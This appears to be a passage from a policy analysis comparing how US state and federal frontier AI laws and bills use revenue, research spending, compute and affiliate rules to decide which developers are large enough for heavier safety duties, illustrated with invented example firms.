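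The FRONTIER Act has not become law. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported later that month that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. News outlets had reported no further progress on the FRONTIER Act by early December.

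### The triggers compared

All six texts in the table use 10^26 operations, but they differ in how they measure the company.

| Law or bill | Model test | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | None for basic duties; more than $500 million in annual revenue for the rest | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models | Replaced March 2026 |
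| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | None for basic duties; more than $500 million in annual revenue for the rest | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | None for basic duties; more than $500 million in annual revenue for the rest, including audits | Enacted July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in annual revenue for any duties; more than $500 million for the heaviest | Discussion draft |
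| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | None for basic duties. Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months | No reported action since referral to House committees |

The choice of measure can reverse which of two companies has the heavier duties. Suppose a research company has $20 million a year in revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years, including $200 million on training one frontier model. A retailer has $40 billion a year in revenue and has spent $600 million on AI over the same period. It has trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $80 million.

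Under the three state laws as they now stand, the retailer is a large frontier developer and the research company isn't. The June draft would treat the retailer the same way and exempt the research company altogether. Under the FRONTIER Act, the research company would count as large and the retailer would have only the basic duties. The first RAISE Act would have covered the research company but not the retailer. If company size is meant to indicate who is doing the most advanced work, the two texts that count spending work better here.

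### Why the states chose revenue

The states use the same revenue test largely because they copied one another. California added the test to spare start-ups. New York then took California's definition as part of a deal to adopt much of California's law, and Illinois used the same definitions a few months later. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that three legislatures separately judged revenue to be the best measure.

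When states copy each other's definitions, companies can work out their status once and apply the answer in each of those states. Morrison Foerster says New York's amendment will likely make it easier to comply across states. A state considering a better measure would have to weigh the improvement against the burden on developers of following two sets of definitions.

Revenue is also simpler to establish than the training cost New York first used, because companies already calculate revenue for their accounts and taxes. Under the first RAISE Act, a developer had to decide which training run was the final one and estimate what that run would have cost at market prices, even if the developer had used its own chips.

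Despite these reasons, the federal sponsors dropped the states' $500 million revenue threshold within seven weeks of starting with it in June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Franklin as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and Obernolte as saying that the bill concentrates on the largest developers. Both remarks would apply equally well to a revenue threshold, and neither explains why the sponsors decided to count development spending too.

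## Choosing between revenue, research spending and compute spending

The three state laws use revenue to decide which frontier developers are large, while the FRONTIER Act uses revenue and development spending together. A legislature could also measure compute spending, capital expenditure, valuation, headcount or users. Some of these measures show whether a company can afford to comply, while others show how much effort it puts into building capable models or how many people its products reach.

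| Measure | What it mainly tracks | Records that show it | When it is known | How a company could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | Ability to pay | Audited accounts, tax returns | After the year ends | Book only its own share of sales through partners; delay sales |
| AI research spending | Effort to build capable models | Internal cost records | Budget in advance, actual figure after the year ends | Label research as product work; have a partner pay |
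| Compute spending | Scale of training, and of use if the law counts it | Cloud bills, chip and electricity records | Estimate before training, bills afterwards | Find cheaper chips; move work outside the count |
| Capital expenditure | Ownership of chips and data centres | Cash-flow statements | Each quarter for listed companies | Rent instead of buying |
| Valuation | Investors' expectations | Share prices, funding documents | Daily if listed, otherwise at each funding round | Borrow; postpone a funding round |
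| Headcount | Ability to staff compliance work | Payroll and tax records | Monthly or quarterly | Use contractors; automate jobs |
| Users | Reach | The developer's own logs | Monthly, after release | Sell through other companies; let people use the product without an account |

### Revenue

A company with high revenue can generally pay for auditors and compliance staff, even if it makes no profit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue is weaker evidence of capability, because it depends on what customers have bought rather than what the company is developing.

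A revenue test can also lag well behind a company's growth. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. If sales grew at a steady percentage rate in between, the company earned roughly $370 million in 2024. This estimate is consistent with *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which calculated that revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $16.9 billion, was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. That implies revenue of just under $200 million in the 2024 quarter. A test of $500 million in the preceding calendar year would therefore have treated Anthropic as a small developer throughout 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion.

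Outsiders often can't check a private company's revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* noted that Anthropic had published annualised rates but no quarterly revenue, margins or net income. That changed in October 2026, when the company made its filing for a stock market listing public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year, based on the filing. But the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. To apply a revenue test to an unlisted lab, a state needs the power to see the lab's accounts or tax returns.

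Two accountants can also reach different totals for the same sales. The definitions in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the FRONTIER Act don't explain what counts as gross revenue. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. American accounting rules also permit a net method, in which the developer counts only its own share.

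Suppose a developer makes all its sales through a cloud company, which keeps 20 percent of the $600 million that customers pay. The developer's revenue is $600 million by the gross method and $480 million by the net method, so it passes California's $500 million threshold only by the gross method. The word "gross" in the statute favours the higher figure, but the developer could argue that the cloud company was the seller and that the developer's own gross revenue was only $480 million.

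### Research spending

Spending on AI research is more closely tied than revenue to what a frontier law is meant to regulate. A company that spends $1 billion a year developing general-purpose models is trying to build very capable ones, even if it has no customers. But spending is an imperfect measure of capability, because a lab with better training data or methods may match a rival that spends much more.

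A company's spending on AI research is harder to check than its revenue. A large technology company's accounts may give its total research costs, but that total can include work on phones, chips and advertising software. A regulator would need internal records showing how the company divides its engineers and computers among projects. Many disputes would concern shared resources, such as a cluster of chips that trains models when customers don't need it.

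### How to define development spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers a company that has "spent" more than $1 billion in a year on advanced AI research, but it doesn't specify how to count that spending. Two later texts provide a definition.

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by Ball (2025), counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures predominantly attributable to" frontier AI research and excludes general corporate overhead. GAAP, or generally accepted accounting principles, is the standard American set of rules for company accounts. The draft's description of frontier AI research is almost the same as the Carnegie paper's. A developer would have to publish a safety framework once this spending reached $1 billion over the preceding 36 months, an average of $333 million a year, which is a third of the rate in the Carnegie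 clause. The draft has no compute threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) uses the same amount and period for its large tier but counts the money differently. It defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts that a company has "paid or incurred" to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI, whether the company expenses or capitalises them.

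A company expenses a cost when it charges the whole amount against that year's income. It capitalises a cost when it records the purchase as an asset and spreads the charge over several years, as companies normally do with computer equipment. Suppose a lab buys $900 million of training chips, spreads the cost over five years, and spends $50 million a year on researchers. After three years, its total under the FRONTIER Act is $900 million for chips plus $150 million for researchers, or $1.05 billion, which passes the spending test. If Ball's definition counts only the yearly charges, the chips add $180 million a year, or $540 million over three years, and the total is $690 million. A lab that rented the same computing power for $900 million would pass both tests.

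The term "GAAP-recognized" could also cover the full price of the chips as soon as they appear on the balance sheet, so the draft needs clearer wording. The FRONTIER Act's approach is better here, because a lab shouldn't be able to avoid the law by owning its chips.

One advantage of accounting rules is that auditors already apply them. Another is that they cover payments that involve no cash, such as when a lab pays researchers partly in shares or gives an investor stock in exchange for computing power. Accountants have established methods for valuing both, whereas the phrase "paid or incurred" leaves more room for argument.

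The word "predominantly" in Ball's draft creates another problem. Read literally, it would count the whole cost of a $500 million cluster used for frontier research 60 percent of the time, but none of it if the figure were 40 percent. The FRONTIER Act uses only the phrase "attributable to", which more naturally allows a company to count the relevant share of the cost.

The federal bill also counts spending on all AI development, while Ball counts only frontier research. A carmaker can't become a large frontier developer under the bill without training a frontier model, because the bill also has a compute test. But if it trains one, its spending on self-driving software could push it into a higher tier.

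Because spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the threshold, a developer $10 million short of it would cross it by spending $10 million on safety tests. Congress could remove this disincentive by excluding both categories, but developers would then have a reason to label other work as security.

The texts also differ in how soon a developer must act. The FRONTIER Act checks the totals on the first day of each month. After the Act's initial one-year grace period, a newly large developer has 90 days to publish its framework. Ball allows 120 days from when the developer's audited financial statements first show that it has reached the threshold. A developer that passes $1 billion in February 2029 would need a framework by the end of May under the FRONTIER Act. If auditors finish its 2029 accounts in March 2030, Ball's deadline would fall in July 2030, fourteen months later.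 Under Ball's text, a private company that never had its accounts audited might have no deadline.

### Compute spending and capital expenditure

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested compute spending as an alternative to total research spending. Compute spending is easier to verify because of cloud bills, but it leaves out salaries and data, so it is a less informative measure for a lab that improves its models mainly through better research.

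A drafter has to decide whether to count what a company paid for computing power or its market price. The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used market prices, so a lab could not lower its total by getting a discount from an investor. But it counted only the final training run, so a lab could still lower its total by doing more of the work in earlier experiments.

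The drafter also has to separate the computing power used for training from that used to serve customers. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, equal to 55 percent of its revenue. If a law counted everything a company spends on running models, the developer of a popular product could cross the threshold even if it trained very little. If the law counted only training, the regulator would need a breakdown that ordinary accounts may not provide.

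Capital expenditure is a poor measure for labs that rent their computers. When a cloud company builds a data centre for a lab, the construction cost is the cloud company's capital expenditure, even if the cloud company never trains a model, and the lab's own figure may stay small. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes Anthropic's multibillion-dollar commitments to cloud providers, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

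A regulator also cannot judge a lab's size by how much of its investors' money it has used. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is only slightly more than six months of its compute and infrastructure expenses, because customers' payments covered much of the company's costs. A spending test should therefore count spending without subtracting income.

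### Valuation, headcount and users

Unlike revenue, valuation can identify a well-funded lab before it sells anything. Private valuations sometimes become public through investors. AllMind found that Amazon, in its accounts for the second quarter of 2026, raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion after the lab's funding rounds. But a valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, so it can change even when the lab's work doesn't. A fall in the stock market could take a developer below the threshold in the middle of a training run.

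American bank regulation measures size by assets, and banks with at least $250 billion face closer supervision. A bank's assets are largely its loans and investments, so they roughly indicate how much harm its failure could do. An AI lab's assets, such as cash and equipment, have no similar connection to the harm its models might do.

Headcount is the weakest of these measures for frontier AI. A small research team can direct a very large training run, and a lab that automates its own research may employ fewer people as its models become more capable. Headcount makes sense only for duties that are hard to meet without staff, such as running an internal reporting channel.

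Counting users is useful if the law concerns a product's reach. Ball's draft requires a public statement of intended behaviour from any developer that averages at least 25 million monthly users in the United States over twelve months, if children might foreseeably use its products. A product that launched three months ago and has had 60 million users each month would average only 15 million, so its developer would not yet have to publish the statement unless it had enough other users or had designed the model primarily for children.

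Ball counts each person who starts an "authenticated session" or a request through the developer's programming interface, so people who use a chatbot without logging in may not count. A bigger problem is counting people who use a model through another company's product. If a bank builds a lab's model into an app with 30 million users, the lab may see only the bank's account. InterCapital estimated that businesses provide about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so a count of its direct users could greatly understate how many people depend on its models. The draft would let the Federal Trade Commission set the counting method. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting regulators consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

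### Tests joined by "and" and by "or"

The reach of a size threshold depends on how the law combines its tests. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave examples that the company had discussed internally, of about $100 million in annual revenue "or" about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Anthropic didn't make clear whether a law should contain both tests or whether legislators should choose one. California's privacy committee took only the revenue figure. If it had adopted both and joined them with "or", SB 53 could have placed its heavier duties on a lab with large research costs and no customers.

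Anthropic (2026) removed the ambiguity in a new framework in June. The framework would cover developers with models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, if they also have more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It no longer mentions capital expenditure. Counting only revenue from AI keeps out most companies in other industries, though it may be hard to say how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

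The new test has this form:

compute *and* (AI revenue *or* research spending)

The brackets exclude a company that spent $2 billion a year on AI for robots but never trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Without them, someone could read the rule as "(compute and AI revenue) or research spending", which would include that company.

Joining tests with "and" makes a law cover fewer developers than joining them with "or", and also makes the law easier to avoid. A developer can escape a law that requires high revenue *and* high spending by staying below either threshold, but it has to stay below both if the law requires only one of them.

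Whether a law requires developers to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, or just one of them, can greatly affect its errors. Suppose each test misses 10 percent of the developers that the law should cover, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring both would miss 19 percent, because only 81 percent would meet both tests (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Requiring just one would miss only 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If each test also wrongly covers 10 percent of the developers that the law should leave alone, requiring both would wrongly cover 1 percent of them, and requiring just one would wrongly cover 19 percent. In practice the mistakes are related, since companies that spend heavily tend to have high revenue, so the real differences would be smaller.

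Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a trigger that a company could meet through either compute spending or total research spending. Research spending already includes the cost of training, so if both thresholds were $1 billion, a test based on training compute would cover no additional companies. To cover more, the compute test would need a lower threshold or would have to include the cost of serving customers.

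### Four invented firms

The example below compares four companies under the Carnegie wording, SB 53, the first RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. All four companies operate in California and New York, have no affiliates, and have had unchanged annual revenue and spending for three years. A dollar buys 2 × 10^18 operations.

- The **established lab** has $20 billion a year in revenue and spends $8 billion a year on frontier research. Its largest model took 2 × 10^27 operations, at a compute cost of $1 billion.
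- The **pre-revenue lab** sells nothing and spends $1.5 billion a year on frontier research. Its largest model took 4 × 10^26 operations and cost $200 million in compute.
- The **retailer** has $600 billion a year in revenue and spends $200 million a year on one frontier model. The final training run took 2.4 × 10^26 operations and cost $120 million. The company develops no other AI.
- The **small lab** has $30 million a year in revenue and spends $100 million a year on frontier research. Its largest model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations and cost $47.5 million. The lab did not distil it from a frontier model.

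| Firm | Carnegie wording | SB 53 | First RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | Covered | All duties | Covered | Very large: all duties |
| Pre-revenue lab | Covered | Basic duties | Covered | Basic duties |
| Retailer | Not covered | All duties | Covered | Basic duties |
| Small lab | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All four texts cover the established lab, so the choice of measure makes little difference for the biggest AI companies. It matters most for the pre-revenue lab and the retailer.

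SB 53 treats these two companies the wrong way round. Only the retailer must publish a safety framework, even though the pre-revenue lab spends seven and a half times as much on frontier AI and has trained a larger model. This also fits poorly with the law's own aim, because when California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider how to make "large frontier developer" apply to "well-resourced" developers. A lab that can spend $1.5 billion a year is well resourced, and the department could recommend a spending test as an alternative to revenue.

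The Carnegie wording covers the pre-revenue lab but leaves out the retailer, which has the most money of the four and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exempting the retailer would be reasonable for a duty such as vetting research staff, if it has only a small team. The exemption is harder to justify for incident reporting, which would cost the retailer almost nothing and could warn the government of a serious danger.

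The first RAISE Act treats the established lab, the pre-revenue lab and the retailer alike, but which companies it covers depends on the price of computing. If computing had been half the price when the pre-revenue lab and the retailer began their first large runs, the pre-revenue lab's run would have cost exactly $100 million and the retailer's $60 million, and the act would have covered neither company.

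The pre-revenue lab has spent $4.5 billion over 36 months, far more than the $1 billion needed for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. It avoids the heavier duties because that tier also requires more than $50 million in revenue. Interest on the lab's savings could even move it into the large tier, though that shouldn't decide whether a lab must write a safety framework. If it kept $2 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest, it would earn $80 million a year, enough to pass the revenue test if interest counts as gross revenue.

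The retailer's tier under the same bill depends on work unrelated to its frontier model. It has spent $600 million over the period, and the large tier starts at $1 billion. If it also spent $134 million a year on software for sales forecasts and warehouse robots, it would pass that threshold and have to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. Counting only frontier research, as Ball does, would avoid this.

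None of the four texts covers the small lab. If it trained its model with 6 percent more compute, it would have basic duties under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but still none under the other two. A spending threshold would cover the lab only if it were set below $100 million a year, which is a tenth of the Carnegie figure, and it would then cover many more companies.

Anthropic's 2026 test and Ball's draft would both cover the two larger labs and leave out the small lab. They would also leave out the retailer, as long as it earned no more than $500 million a year from AI. Of the measures here, frontier research spending therefore best identifies the companies doing the most advanced work. Adding revenue as an alternative test, as Anthropic does, also covers successful companies that spend less on research, without exempting labs that have no customers.

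A legislature can use different measures for different duties. It could follow Ball in using the number of users for statements of intended behaviour and research spending for safety frameworks, and it could keep revenue as the measure for audits.

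## Which affiliates and which years count towards the threshold

A lab can be a division of a large company, a subsidiary with its own accounts, or an independent firm that depends on a large company's money. A size threshold will treat these labs very differently unless the law states whose money to count. For example, Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, is one of the best-funded AI developers in the world, but it might look small under a revenue test that counted only its own sales to outsiders.

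Drafters count the revenue or spending of a developer's affiliates towards the threshold, along with the developer's own. This doesn't give the affiliates any duties. If a parent's revenue makes its lab a large frontier developer, the lab has to write the safety framework, not the parent.

### Three definitions of an affiliate

California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, but it doesn't define control. Federal securities rules describe affiliates in nearly the same words and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. If a California court borrowed that definition, it would have to find out who actually makes the company's decisions.

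Under Ball's draft statute, one entity controls another if it has at least 25 percent of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the governing body, or otherwise exercises "a controlling influence".

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define control either. The U.S. House text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this covers a parent that owns its lab through a holding company but not one that owns its lab directly. A court would probably try to avoid that odd result, but Congress could fix the wording by adding "directly or".

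| Relationship to the lab | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent that owns the whole lab | Counts | Counts if it owns the lab through another company; otherwise doubtful | Counts |
| Investor with 27 percent of the votes and no other power | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count | Counts |
| Two equal owners of a joint venture | Unclear, because neither can decide alone | Unclear | Both count |
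| Foreign parent | Counts, including its revenue abroad | Revenue counts, but some spending abroad may not | Counts |

Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI, became a subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026). SpaceX's revenue therefore counts towards the lab's total under SB 53. It may have counted before the merger too, if Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, states that he can control the outcome of shareholder votes.

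Musk's carmaker, Tesla, is a harder case. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Musk holds 84 percent of the votes at SpaceX but only 20 percent at Tesla. His Tesla share is below Ball's 25 percent, so Tesla would be an affiliate of SpaceX only if Musk had a controlling influence over it in some other way. Tesla also invested $2 billion in xAI before the merger, but in preferred stock, which often carries few or no votes. SpaceX is so large that Tesla's status makes no difference to SpaceXAI under SB 53, but the same question could matter for a founder with two smaller companies. According to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company is evaluating a combination with Tesla, and a merger would settle the question for Musk's companies.

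### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company "on an as-converted diluted basis", according to OpenAI. This figure counts all rights to future shares as if their holders had already used them, so it measures ownership and may differ from Microsoft's share of the votes. Fortune (2025) reported that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company. Yet the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's $135 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

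Microsoft is therefore probably not an affiliate of OpenAI under SB 53. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). But a supplier doesn't control a customer just because the customer buys a lot from it.

Under Ball's definition, Microsoft would be an affiliate if its 27 percent stake carried the same share of the votes. Issuing new shares could reverse that. If an investor holds 27 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells nine more to other people, the investor's stake falls to 24.8 percent. The investor's money then no longer counts automatically, even though nobody's influence over the company has changed much.

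The 25 percent line can also group competing companies together. If one fund has 25 percent of the votes in two rival labs, both labs count as under common control. If each has spent $600 million on frontier research over three years, their combined spending is $1.2 billion, and both would have to publish a safety framework under Ball's draft, even if they share only an investor. The advantage of a fixed percentage is that a regulator can check it against a list of shareholders. A legislature could keep this advantage and avoid the worst results by letting investors prove that they have no real control.

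### Money that moves within a group or comes from abroad

SB 53 doesn't mention sales between a developer and its affiliates. Suppose a lab earns $300 million from customers. Its sister company rents out computers, earning $100 million from outsiders and $150 million from the lab. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million, which is above California's threshold. Consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one business, would leave out the internal sale and show $400 million. Consolidated revenue is a better measure of the group's resources, and the law should specify it.

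None of the three texts excludes a foreign parent, but two of them make its spending harder to count. The FRONTIER Act covers spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, so a parent could argue that research done entirely in its own country doesn't count. Ball's draft relies on American accounting rules, which many foreign companies don't use. Under either text, an American regulator may struggle to get the parent's records.

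### Splitting a company to stay below the threshold

A lab that spends $1.6 billion a year on research could try to stay under the threshold by splitting the work among four companies that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to their own proposal, and their sample wording, read literally, would cover none of the four. Under any of the three affiliate definitions, a simple split like this should fail because one owner controls all four companies, although the owner could dispute that under the FRONTIER Act because of its wording about intermediaries.

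A more careful developer could give up formal ownership by having friendly investors set up a separate company, then controlling that company's research through a contract. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond by relying on several existing legal doctrines, some of which would be considerably more useful here than others.

**Veil piercing** lets a court make a company's owners pay what the company owes. The details vary by state, but a California court generally has to find that the owner and the company have no real separate existence, for example because they mix their money, and that treating them as separate would produce an unfair result. The doctrine could help California collect a fine from a parent that had left its lab without any money. It would be less useful for adding up a group's budgets, because a well-advised group keeps separate accounts and holds separate board meetings.

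The **integrated enterprise test** in labour law is a closer match, because courts already use it to decide whether companies meet a size threshold. The main federal law against job discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 workers. To decide whether to count two companies' workers together, a court considers how far their operations overlap, whether they have the same managers, whether one controls labour relations for both, and whether they have common ownership or financial control. No single factor is decisive. For AI labs, a court could consider who directs the research and whether the companies share researchers, chips and unreleased models. The court would need a basis in the statute for this, and SB 53 probably provides one because it leaves "control" undefined.

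**Common control in banking** comes from the Bank Holding Company Act. A company controls a bank if it has 25 percent of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of most directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence over the bank. Ball's definition is almost the same. A court can't apply a banking statute to an AI lab, so a legislature has to write the test into the new law, as Ball did. The controlling-influence test also depends on an agency that understands complicated ownership. The Federal Reserve has long experience of this, but Ball would leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, which would have to develop its own rules for AI companies.

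Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies. Its purpose is to divide money among creditors, so it has little bearing on a spending threshold.

They add that a sham division should be obvious because few companies are at the frontier. This is convincing for a lab as well known as OpenAI, but less so for a company just above the threshold, which has the most to gain from splitting and which a regulator may never have examined.

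### Which year's figures count

Depending on the measuring period, a company can become covered a year earlier or later. Suppose a lab opens in January 2027 and soon begins training a model that will take more than 10^26 operations. Its revenue is $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028. It spends $450 million on frontier research in 2027 and $100 million a month in 2028, for a total of $1.2 billion that year. It has no affiliates, and all the rules in the table are already in force.

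| Rule | Figures that count | Lab passes the test | Safety framework due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie sample wording | Research spending last year, or planned for this year | January 1, 2028, if the budget is ready by then | Depends on the duties the legislature chooses |
| Ball's draft | Research spending over a rolling 36 months | Mid-June 2028 | June 29, 2029, if auditors first show the total on March 1 |
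| FRONTIER Act | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, checked on the first of each month | July 1, 2028 | September 29, 2028 |
| SB 53 | Revenue in the preceding calendar year | January 1, 2029 | January 1, 2029 |

The lab has SB 53's basic duties from 2027, because it has begun to train a frontier model. The heavier duties start only after its highest-revenue year has ended, but before it has closed its accounts for that year. The law gives it no extra time to write the framework. A lab whose revenue for the year is close to $500 million in December may not know on January 1 whether it is a large frontier developer.

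California could shorten the delay and still use revenue by testing the previous twelve months instead of the previous calendar year. Suppose the lab earned $25 million in each quarter of 2027, then $200 million, $400 million, $600 million and $800 million in the quarters of 2028. By July 1, 2028, its revenue over the previous twelve months would be $650 million. A rolling test would cover the lab then, six months earlier than the calendar-year test.

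Planned spending gives the earliest date, but a company could approve a budget of $990 million in January and raise it in October. A regulator would need to see board papers and chip contracts to tell whether the company set the first budget honestly. The FRONTIER Act's monthly check uses money already spent, which is easier to prove, and catches the lab only six months later.

A long period also keeps a company under the law after it shrinks. If the lab stopped all research at the end of 2028, it would remain a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act until April 1, 2031, when its spending over the previous 36 months would have fallen to $900 million. If its sales ended too, SB 53's heavier duties would end on January 1, 2030. The longer period makes sense for duties such as protecting a model from theft, since the lab would still have the model.

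SB 53 also doesn't specify whether revenue that an affiliate earned before a merger counts towards the threshold. Suppose a company that had $5 billion in revenue in 2027 buys a small frontier developer in March 2028. The natural reading is that the developer becomes large on the day of the sale, because it now has an affiliate with that much revenue in the preceding year. But the developer could argue that the buyer's revenue counts only from the time they became affiliates. The first reading is better if the aim is to find well-resourced developers, because the buyer's money is available immediately.

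### Who trained the model

All this assumes it is clear which company is the developer. Suppose an oil company pays a research firm $400 million to build a general-purpose model. The research firm designs the model and runs the training, which takes 3 × 10^26 operations on a cloud company's chips. The three companies have no ownership ties.

The research firm is clearly a frontier developer under SB 53, because it trained the model and used enough computing power to pass the threshold. The cloud company probably isn't one, because it rented out the chips and its customer used them. The oil company arguably "initiated" the training by ordering the model, but it could argue that it never used any computing power itself.

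The answer determines whether anyone has the heavier duties. If the research firm has no other income, its revenue is below $500 million, so it has only the basic duties. The oil company's revenue is far above the threshold, but it has the heavier duties only if it also counts as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act also refers to training or initiating training, so it leaves much the same doubt.

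Ball's draft deals with this more directly by defining a developer as someone who both determines the objectives of training and performs or directs the training or release of the model. If the oil company sets the goals and supervises the work, it is the developer. If it only describes the product it wants and leaves the rest to the research firm, the research firm is the developer. An investor or cloud provider that does neither isn't a developer, even if the project couldn't happen without it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, which Fortune reported would last until 2032, wouldn't make Microsoft the developer of OpenAI's models either.

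SB 53's wording also leaves room for a company to split the training itself between subsidiaries. One subsidiary could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and pass it to a sister company, which uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither subsidiary used more than 10^26. The affiliate clause doesn't combine their computing power, because it only adds up revenue. A court might decide that their parent initiated the whole project. California could remove the doubt by counting the computing power that a developer's affiliates and contractors use on the same model.

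## Whether company thresholds stay accurate for longer than compute thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based trigger to need changing "much less frequently" than a model-based one, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. Published growth rates support only part of this claim. A spending threshold stays close to the leading developers' level for somewhat longer than a compute threshold does, but it sooner becomes a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

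A legislature may want to cover the companies at the frontier, or every company that can build something dangerous. These may be the same companies at first, but the two groups diverge over time because the most advanced models keep getting more expensive while any particular ability gets cheaper. The legislature therefore has to keep raising its threshold to follow the frontier, or keep lowering it to cover every company that can build a model with the dangerous ability.

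### How quickly the frontier leaves a threshold behind

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence range of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Two years after the frontier reaches a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, training a frontier model would take 16 times that much compute at fourfold growth and 25 times at fivefold growth.

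In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model known to have passed the threshold, so those two years end in February 2027. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took only about 5 × 10^26 operations. But developers now publish fewer details about training, so the largest run to date probably took more.

Spending at the frontier also grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than training compute because chips improve. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If a legislature set a spending threshold equal to the leading companies' research budgets today, and those budgets grew as fast as training costs, they would be about 12 times the threshold in two years.

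A compute threshold set at the frontier would be ten times too low after about 17 months, and a spending threshold after about 22. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, AI labs' revenue triples each year, so a revenue threshold would be ten times too low after about 25 months. By this measure, company thresholds would last about five to eight months longer than compute thresholds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a better argument, which is that improving chips will let more companies afford to cross a compute threshold but not a spending threshold. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million today. If chips keep improving by 49 percent a year, the same operations will cost about $30 million in three years, and many more companies will be able to pay for them. A company will still have to spend $1 billion to pass a $1 billion threshold, so that threshold can exclude small firms even if the leaders'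 budgets grow far beyond it.

A spending test covers new competitors without an amendment, as soon as their budgets are large enough. xAI was only about two years old when it released Grok 3, so a law that listed the frontier companies by name in 2022 would not have covered it.

### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

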